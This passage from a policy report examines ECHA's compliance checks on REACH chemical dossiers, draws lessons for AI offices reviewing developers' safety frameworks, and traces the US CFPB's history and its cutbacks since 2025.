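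Some substances also fit the rules badly. *ECHA compliance checks on REACH dossiers* notes that chemicals with several constituents or a variable composition have to meet the same testing requirements as simple ones. It presents cases where ECHA rejected companies' substitutes for standard tests and the companies defended their choices. These look like the cases that worried Wijen, where uniform rules leave too little room for judgement.

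But the reply explains only part of the problem, because BfR found that the substitute data and the reasons for omitting tests were often inadequate. The law requires the company to justify omitting a test, and a company that sincerely wants to spare animals can still write a careful justification. Avoiding a test also saves money, sometimes hundreds of thousands of euros, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the company's main motive was to spare animals or to save money.

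### What checking more files can achieve

In June 2019 the European Commission and ECHA launched a plan to scrutinise all registrations by 2027 (European Commission, *Chemicals*, 2019). EU governments called for such a plan the same month. In 2020 the EU raised the legal minimum share of files that ECHA must check for compliance from 5 to 20 percent. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach 20 percent for chemicals of at least 100 tonnes a year, and has until the end of 2027 for smaller volumes. The European Commission (2020) considered 20 percent realistic given the agency's resources.

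The table shows what the change could achieve in a hypothetical set of 100 files, 60 of which are deficient. It compares choosing files at random with targeting accurate enough that nine out of ten chosen files are deficient, and it assumes that a check always finds the deficiency.

| Files checked | Deficient files found at random | Deficient files found with good targeting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
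| 20 | 12 | 18 |

Checking four times as many files finds four times as many deficient ones. Targeting helps less here because most of the files are deficient, so a random choice usually finds one. But checking 20 percent of the files with good targeting still misses 42 of the 60 deficient ones.

Targeted checks also don't show how common deficient files are overall. If ECHA checks the 20 most suspicious files out of 100 and finds 18 deficient, it still cannot tell whether the other 80 are mostly good or mostly bad. A few random checks would find fewer problems but give a fairer picture of the whole, as the German studies did. ECHA's plan, backed by the European Commission (2019), partly deals with this by screening all the files and reserving full checks for those that seem to need them.

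More checks do not necessarily deter companies either. Suppose a study costs €500,000 and the only consequence of leaving it out is that ECHA may later demand it. A company that skips the study expects to spend €25,000 if the chance of a check is 5 percent, and €100,000 if it is 20 percent. Even if ECHA checked every file, the company would only pay later for a study it should have paid for at the start. ECHA cannot punish the company, so deterrence also depends on whether another body does.

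### After ECHA sends a decision

JD Supra reports that ECHA passed the 20 percent mark in 2023. That year the agency carried out 301 compliance checks, which covered more than 1,750 registrations. A single check may apply to several companies' files because companies share data.

From 2021 to 2025, ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 files and sent 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 pieces of information, an average of between five and six per decision, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*. By then it had covered 34.5 percent of the substances sold in volumes above 100 tonnes. This work is substantive, since new studies cost a company money and can reveal unknown dangers.

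Since reaching the target, ECHA has done fewer checks. It completed 190 in 2025, over a third fewer than in 2023, and missed its goal of 200. It also finished reviewing companies' responses to 180 earlier decisions, against a goal of 200. ECHA blames changes in its teams' capacity and computer problems in the first half of the year. It may also have chosen harder cases, but the decline is what one would expect from an agency that had met the most urgent part of a numerical target.

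A general shortage of money or staff is not an obvious explanation. ECHA has roughly 600 staff and had a budget of €138.7 million in 2025. Companies' fees provided about €29 million for its work on REACH and chemical labelling, and the EU contributed €77.8 million. Only 1.5 percent of its temporary agents, who hold most of its permanent posts, left during the year. The EU AI Office would probably struggle to keep turnover that low, because private companies offer some AI researchers a million dollars and rarely offer toxicologists that much. But ECHA also has to prepare for new duties on drinking water, batteries, packaging and toys, and it says in its report that new tasks sometimes arrive before the resources for them.

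Even when the process works, a weak file can remain weak for several years after ECHA first opens it. ECHA has a year to draft a decision, and the company and national authorities can then comment on it. The company can appeal, which suspends the decision. If the company has to run a long animal study, it may need another year or two before ECHA can review the results.

In 2024 ECHA finished reviewing whether companies had supplied the information it asked for on 241 substances. They had done so in about 70 percent of cases, according to JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. This suggests that most of the missing information was obtainable, although some companies may have run a test they thought pointless to end the dispute.

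ECHA referred the other 30 percent to EU member states, because only national authorities can inspect companies or fine them. In 2025 it passed on every such failure without delay. These referrals show that ECHA did its own part, but not that the companies faced any penalty. ECHA also invalidated or revoked 206 registrations in 2025, but this was less strict than it sounds, because its report links these powers to companies that no longer exist, substances that companies have stopped making, and EU sanctions.

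National inspectors are also the only ones likely to catch companies that never submit a file. In a targeted project on imports, they found that one in three substances in mixtures lacked a registration (EU Chemicals Platform, *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products*, 2026).

Even good files go out of date. Food Packaging Forum cites a 2019 finding that 55 percent of companies had no system for updating their files and 18 percent were breaking their legal duty to update them. ECHA still named late updates as a problem in its 2026 report on the law, which Certifico (2026) summarises.

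Britain copied REACH into its own law after leaving the EU, but most of the files it held at the end of 2025 contained little data. The Health and Safety Executive completed only 13 compliance checks that year, according to its *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*. This looks like isomorphic mimicry, since Britain has the register without most of the information that makes it useful. But the government had a sensible reason to postpone the submission deadlines, because many companies would have had to pay again for data that ECHA already held.

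### The abandoned revision

In October 2020 the Commission promised a comprehensive revision of REACH, then repeatedly postponed it. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which vets the Commission's proposals, rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She said companies needed certainty. The Daily Tribune's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules* adds that Europe's chemical industry was struggling with high energy costs and Asian competition.

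REACH stays in force. El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) lists what the decision leaves unresolved, including out-of-date files and uneven enforcement across countries. These are two of the weaknesses that more compliance checks cannot fix. The Commission can still change the law's technical annexes without the Parliament, and might do so to require more data on low-volume chemicals. Roswall also mentioned plans to improve enforcement but gave no details.

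Industry lobbied hard against parts of the revision. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, against 14 with civil society, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. The group also estimates that large chemical companies and their associations declare about €46.5 million a year in lobbying spending, around 60 percent more than in 2020, according to El Español. These figures don't prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the industry's economic troubles were real and the Commission's own reviewers had found the draft inadequate.

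### From chemical files to AI safety frameworks

AI offices that rely on company-written documents, such as the safety frameworks that New York and California require, can expect many of ECHA's problems. The EU AI Office's questions in August about missing training-data summaries resembled a completeness check. ECHA's experience suggests that the Office should start reading the summaries early, before thousands of pages of weak ones come to seem normal. The Commission can fine a developer directly and restrict its model, which gives the Office an advantage over ECHA.

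The largest difference between ECHA and an agency overseeing frontier AI is scale. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances with ECHA, so it has to choose which files to read. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so an office with a few dozen specialists could read all of their frameworks every year.

The office would then face the same sampling problem within each document. A developer's safety report might make 100 factual claims about its tests and safeguards, and the office might have time to verify only 20 independently. If four claims were false, the office would find fewer than one of them on average by checking 20 at random, but could find all four with very good targeting. Targeting matters much more here than it did with the chemical files, because false claims are rarer in this example than deficient files were. The office would need people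 who know which claims are most likely to be wrong and which would matter most if they were.

AI offices also lack standards as detailed as ECHA's. The German scientists could sort 1,932 files in five months because REACH specifies what information a company must provide for each volume of a chemical, and toxicologists have internationally agreed methods for most of the tests. Frontier AI laws mostly leave developers to describe their own approach, so an office might conclude that a developer's framework is weak without being able to show that it breaks the law.

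Time also matters more with AI. A solvent's toxicity doesn't change during a five-year dispute, so the new study is still useful when it arrives, but an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times by then. An AI office would have to finish its checks in weeks, or direct its demands at the developer's testing methods, which the developer will probably use again for its next model.

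## The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before and after 2025

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) polices American mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and other consumer finance. For more than thirteen years it had plenty of staff, paid them well and made large banks compensate their customers. In February 2025 its new leaders stopped almost all of its work within about a week, although Congress had not repealed its powers.

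### An agency designed to resist pressure

Before the 2008 financial crisis, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting consumers of financial products. Most had other priorities, such as keeping banks solvent, and many mortgage brokers and payday lenders escaped federal inspection. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a single consumer regulator in 2007. Congress created the Bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and gave it many of the seven agencies' powers and some new ones, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The Bureau can write rules, sue companies and examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets. It can also examine mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size.

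Congress gave the Bureau two unusual protections. A single director would serve a five-year term, and the president could remove the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Federal Reserve would fund the Bureau, up to 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses (adjusted for labour costs), so the Bureau would not need Congress to approve its budget each year. As Moe argued, an agency's creators want such protections when they fear losing the next election.

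Critics opposed this design immediately. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would block any director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the bureau's budget. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray during a Senate recess in January 2012, but the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013.

### Building capacity

The Bureau opened in July 2011 with some staff from the older agencies and had almost 1,000 employees by autumn 2012. Dodd-Frank required it to pay at least as well as the Federal Reserve, which pays far more than the ordinary civil service. The EU AI Office and the American AI testing centre have no such rule to help them recruit.

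The Bureau also began collecting complaints. If a customer says a bank wrongly charged a fee, the Bureau passes the complaint to the bank and can publish an anonymised record of it. Complaints help individuals, and the Bureau's examiners also use them to decide where to look.

An examination usually took about eight weeks. Examiners looking at insurance sold with credit cards, for example, might read the sales scripts, listen to recorded calls and check whether buyers could ever have made a claim. The Bureau's first public enforcement case began when its examiners found that call centres working for Capital One had misled customers about such products. In July 2012 the bank agreed to refund about $140 million to two million people. In 2024 the Bureau completed 107 examinations of banks and similar institutions and 93 of other companies, according to Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain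 CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the inspector general the Bureau shares with the Fed.

*The Price of Gutting the CFPB*, a report by Senator Warren's minority staff on the Senate Banking Committee, credits the Bureau with returning over $21 billion to consumers since 2011. The Bureau's own total was about the same, but it included cancelled debts and other relief as well as cash. Even so, the Bureau's decisions clearly cost companies a lot of money.

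The Bureau's record is less flattering in its best-known case, in which Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Los Angeles Times reported on the sales pressure behind this in 2013, but the Bureau did not fine the bank until 2016.

Banks also changed some practices without being ordered to. From late 2021, several large banks cut or abolished overdraft fees while the Bureau was publicly criticising such fees. By the Bureau's count, banks' revenue from overdrafts and bounced payments fell from about $12 billion in 2019 to under $6 billion in 2023. Competition from firms that charged no such fees probably contributed.

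### What the Bureau cost borrowers

The economists Andreas Fuster, Matthew Plosser and James Vickery studied the effect of the Bureau's oversight by comparing banks above and below the $10 billion threshold, before and after the Bureau took over. Banks it oversaw made fewer loans through the Federal Housing Administration, which mainly serves riskier borrowers. But borrowers who had fallen behind on their payments were less likely to fall much further behind. Closer oversight therefore seems to have helped some people keep up with their mortgage payments but made it harder for others to get a mortgage.

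Anthony DeFusco, Stephanie Johnson and John Mondragon also studied the rule that lenders must check whether borrowers can repay. Interest rates on the affected mortgages rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but about 15 percent of that lending disappeared. They estimated that the rule would have reduced defaults only slightly during the housing crisis. This is a serious criticism of the rule, though Congress had ordered the Bureau to write a rule of this kind.

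The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a much larger estimate in *Estimating the Cost of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to Consumers* (2026). It put the total cost since 2011 at $237 billion to $369 billion, mostly from higher borrowing costs, which come to $160 to $253 per borrower. Credit Slips' *The Council of Economic Advisers Discredits Itself* (2026) objected that the council had even misdescribed the Bureau's jurisdiction, which the law fixes and the Bureau cannot expand.

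The council's estimate of borrowing costs averages about $16 billion to $25 billion a year over 14 years, while US household debt is well over $10 trillion. The estimate therefore depends on attributing very small differences in interest rates to one agency, which is hard to do reliably. It also does not subtract refunds or the value of prevented fraud.

In contrast, *The Higher Price of Gutting the CFPB*, a report by Warren's minority staff on the Senate Banking Committee, estimates that the cutbacks since February 2025 have cost the public up to $26.5 billion. Most of this comes from the loss of two rules limiting bank fees, according to beSpacific's *Elizabeth Warren says Trump's CFPB overhaul has cost Americans billions*. Neither rule had taken effect when it ended, so the figure mostly represents promised savings that consumers never received.

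### Accountability and the Supreme Court

Critics also argued that nobody could hold the Bureau to account. Voters could elect a president who opposed its policies and still wait years for a new director, and Congress could not use the annual budget to restrain it. The administration and congressional Republicans say the Bureau had grown too large and overreached, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration's changes to the CFPB cost Americans $19 billion* (2026). In a letter to GAO, the Bureau's chief legal officer under its present leadership accused earlier leaders of targeting businesses they disliked, such as payday lenders, without evidence of harm to consumers.

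The Supreme Court accepted the first part of this argument in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), ruling 5–4 that Congress could not restrict the president's ability to dismiss a lone director who held such extensive executive power. The court left the rest of the Bureau intact.

In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Bureau's funding by 7–2. A trade group for payday lenders had argued that the Constitution required Congress to control the Bureau's money more closely, but the court held that a law satisfies the Constitution if it authorises spending from a specified source for specified purposes.

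Removal protection let Cordray stay in office for ten months under President Trump in 2017 and issue a major rule on payday loans. If the protection had survived, Rohit Chopra, whom President Biden appointed in 2021, could have stayed until autumn 2026. But it would also have let Kathleen Kraninger, Trump's appointee, stay under Biden until late 2023. Instead, she resigned at Biden's request on his first day in office. Removal protection slows policy change whether the incoming president wants the Bureau to do more or less.

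### The attempt to shut down the work

Trump dismissed Chopra around the start of February 2025 and soon made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acting head of the Bureau. On 3 February employees received an order to stop enforcement. On 8 February Vought stopped examinations and investigations, and on 10 February he told staff to do no work without permission. In one two-week pay period, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 people being paid not to work, according to the Federal Reserve OIG.

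The Bureau also dismissed all 182 of its probationary and fixed-term staff. It told the probationary employees by letter that their abilities did not fit its needs, but the inspector general found no performance problems among the 182. The employees' union sued, and by the end of March court orders had forced the Bureau to reinstate the staff.

On 11 April an appeals court allowed layoffs if the Bureau first made a specific assessment of which employees it did not need for its legal duties. Six days later the Bureau sent notices to more than 1,400 people, about 87 percent of its staff. Its chief legal officer and two other lawyers had concluded that 207 employees would be enough. The plan would have cut the supervision division from 453 people to 50. Judge Amy Berman Jackson suspended the notices the next day.

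An appeals court panel sided with the administration in August 2025, but the full court set that decision aside in December. In March 2026 Vought proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). In June the appeals court returned the case to Jackson without letting the layoffs begin.

### A director who would not ask for money

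The Fed pays the Bureau whatever amount the director considers reasonably necessary, up to the cap. This protects the Bureau from a hostile Congress better than from a hostile director, who can request nothing. Mick Mulvaney, acting director during Trump's first term, requested $0 for one quarter in 2018 and ran the Bureau on its reserves.

Under Vought, the Bureau received $0 for the quarters beginning in April and October 2025, according to Mondaq's *Fed Transfers Funds To CFPB For Agency Operations*. In November the Justice Department supplied a legal argument for this. Dodd-Frank requires the money to come from the Fed's "combined earnings", which the department interpreted as profits. The Fed had been losing money since September 2022, so on this reading it had no earnings to transfer.

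Jackson ruled on 30 December that "earnings" meant revenue. *CFPB Does An About-face On Its Funding From Fed* (Kaplinsky, 2026) argues that the ruling was wrong. But Vought requested $145 million ten days after it, when the Bureau was perhaps weeks from insolvency, according to *Court Orders Trump Admin to Fund CFPB Watchdog* (Reuters, 2026). In September 2026 an Oregon court became the third to reject the department's reading and the first to find that refusing to request money violated the Constitution (*Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds*, Legal 500, 2026).

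Congress cut the funding more permanently in July 2025, when it lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 percent of the Fed's 2009 expenses in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. In its letter to GAO, the Bureau calls this proof that Congress agreed with Vought. Congress wanted a cheaper agency, but it left the Bureau's legal duties in place and allowed it $466.8 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

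In July 2026 the Bureau's chief financial officer told the court that it could keep its current staff indefinitely under the new cap, according to National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026). But a future director could not afford to restore the old workforce without a new law. From January 2025 to January 2026, pay and benefits cost about $447 million at an annual rate, even though hundreds of people left during that time.

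### The same powers with much less work

The Bureau's capacity to check on companies has fallen much further than its legal authority. Dodd-Frank's consumer protection powers remain unchanged, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO Details CFPB Reorganization, Funding Cuts, and Litigation* (2026). The Bureau also still does routine legal work, such as joining the Fed and another regulator in November 2026 to update a threshold for mortgage appraisals (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

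| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 1,690 in April 2025 | 1,174 in March 2026 |
| Examinations | 200 in 2024 | 64 planned for 2026 |
| Monitoring reviews between examinations | 559 in 2024 | None from the February 2025 orders to January 2026 |
| Employee travel | About $500,000 a month | About $2,500 a month, March–September 2025 |

The Bureau conducted no examinations from the February orders until at least October 2025. Those planned for 2026 are all remote, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB to Slash Examinations, Switch to All-Virtual Reviews* (2026). The Bureau also tells examiners to begin by reading each company a "humility pledge", which promises a different approach from Chopra's. Remote examinations may still be useful, since much of the evidence is in electronic records, and shorter ones may spare companies some pointless questions. But with 64 examinations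 instead of 200, the Bureau cannot cover as much as it did before.

The Bureau also cut back enforcement, pausing 80 investigations and opening only two new ones between February 2025 and January 2026. By August 2025 it had dropped 17 of its 34 active cases, 16 of them in a way that prevents it from suing again over the same claims, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026). Although a later director can restart examinations, they cannot revive those 16 cases.

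In the new judgments, courts ordered two companies to pay penalties of $1 each. The Bureau has long used such penalties to make victims eligible for money from its relief fund when a company cannot compensate them itself. A third company had to pay $4 million.

The Bureau first resumed the work that the law described specifically. Dodd-Frank requires it to run a complaints unit with a telephone number and a database, and most of that unit's work resumed on 3 March 2025. The research division told the chief legal officer that the law required virtually all of its work, and he let the work continue. Dodd-Frank also requires the Bureau to examine companies but sets no minimum number of examinations. The offshore drilling regulator had the opposite problem, because an annual inspection requirement left it little time for other checks.

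Even a specific duty did not protect the work completely. From 11 to 27 February 2025, the complaints system did not pass complaints on to companies, because the Bureau had told the system's support contractor that its contract was ending. Staff did not notice until they returned to work in March, when about 16,400 complaints needed sorting by hand. The Bureau also lost contractors who monitored its computer security, and its security rating fell from the fourth level to the second in the 2025 financial year, according to MeriTalk's *OIG*.

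The stop-work orders are good evidence of resistance to the law itself, because both Vought and Trump have said they want to close the Bureau. Vought told a House panel in July 2026 that it should not "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*. Fewer examinations alone would not show such resistance, since a new government may reasonably want fewer, and the inspector general declined to judge how many there should be. In April 2025 the Bureau also said it would concentrate on clear fraud and on harm to military families, which would be an ordinary change of priorities if its leaders wanted a smaller agency that worked well.

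### How companies have responded

Financial institutions have generally welcomed the promise of more predictable examinations, while consumer advocates fear weaker protection, according to LexBlog's *Reuters Reports on Internal CFPB Warning to Examiners* (2026). The institutions' approval is weak evidence of whether they now treat customers worse, and there is no good measurement of that yet.

Monthly complaints to the bureau rose from about 534,700 in January 2025 to 897,000 in June 2026, but this is weak evidence that companies' conduct worsened. Most complaints have long concerned credit reports, and credit repair firms can help customers file them in large numbers.

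Other things being equal, cutting examinations by two-thirds cuts the expected penalty for a violation by about as much. Companies still have some reasons to comply. The Bureau can generally sue for three years after it discovers a violation, so a company may face a suit under a stricter director. Dodd-Frank also lets state attorneys general enforce much of the law. Kornfeld and Gehn, in *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*, advise companies to expect more cases from states and private plaintiffs as federal ones decline.

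This has already happened to some extent. In 2025 the Bureau dropped a case against Capital One over interest on savings accounts and another against the operator of the payment network Zelle over fraud. New York's attorney general then sued both companies. States can replace some of the Bureau's lawsuits this way, but they would find it harder to replace its regular examinations of the largest banks, which can reveal problems before anybody sues.

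### What the protections delayed

The director's protection from removal was gone by 2025, so it caused no delay. The funding arrangement protected the Bureau for much longer. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2017 and 2018 without cutting the Bureau's funding, and when Vought stopped requesting money, the courts could cite a law that provided it. But neither protection did much to constrain a director who wanted the staff to stop working.

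The union's lawsuit did more to keep the Bureau open than either of the Bureau's special protections. More than a year and a half after the first dismissals, the courts were still preventing the planned mass layoffs, but they could not stop people from leaving. From January 2025 to January 2026, 575 employees resigned, retired or reached the end of their contracts. Staff numbers fell by about 30 percent in the year after April 2025.

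Carpenter's account of reputation suggests that a popular agency has allies who make it risky to attack. The Bureau had fierce defenders, but they were mostly Democrats and consumer groups, whom a Republican administration had little reason to fear. The Bureau might have been harder to attack if more banks had valued it, but winning their support could also have made it more lenient with them.

The layoff case is paused while Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for director, awaits confirmation. A Senate committee approved his nomination on a party-line vote in September (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*), but nobody had reported a confirmation by early December. Senate Republicans were then trying to confirm a package of 103 executive branch nominees before Congress changed hands (Neenan, 2026, *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans' Package of Trump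 Nominees*). If there is still no director on 3 January 2027, the parties must tell the court the next day whether the pause should continue.

The pause does not cover the Bureau's plan, announced in May, to move all its staff to Washington. Cai (2026), in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, expects the move to cause more resignations.
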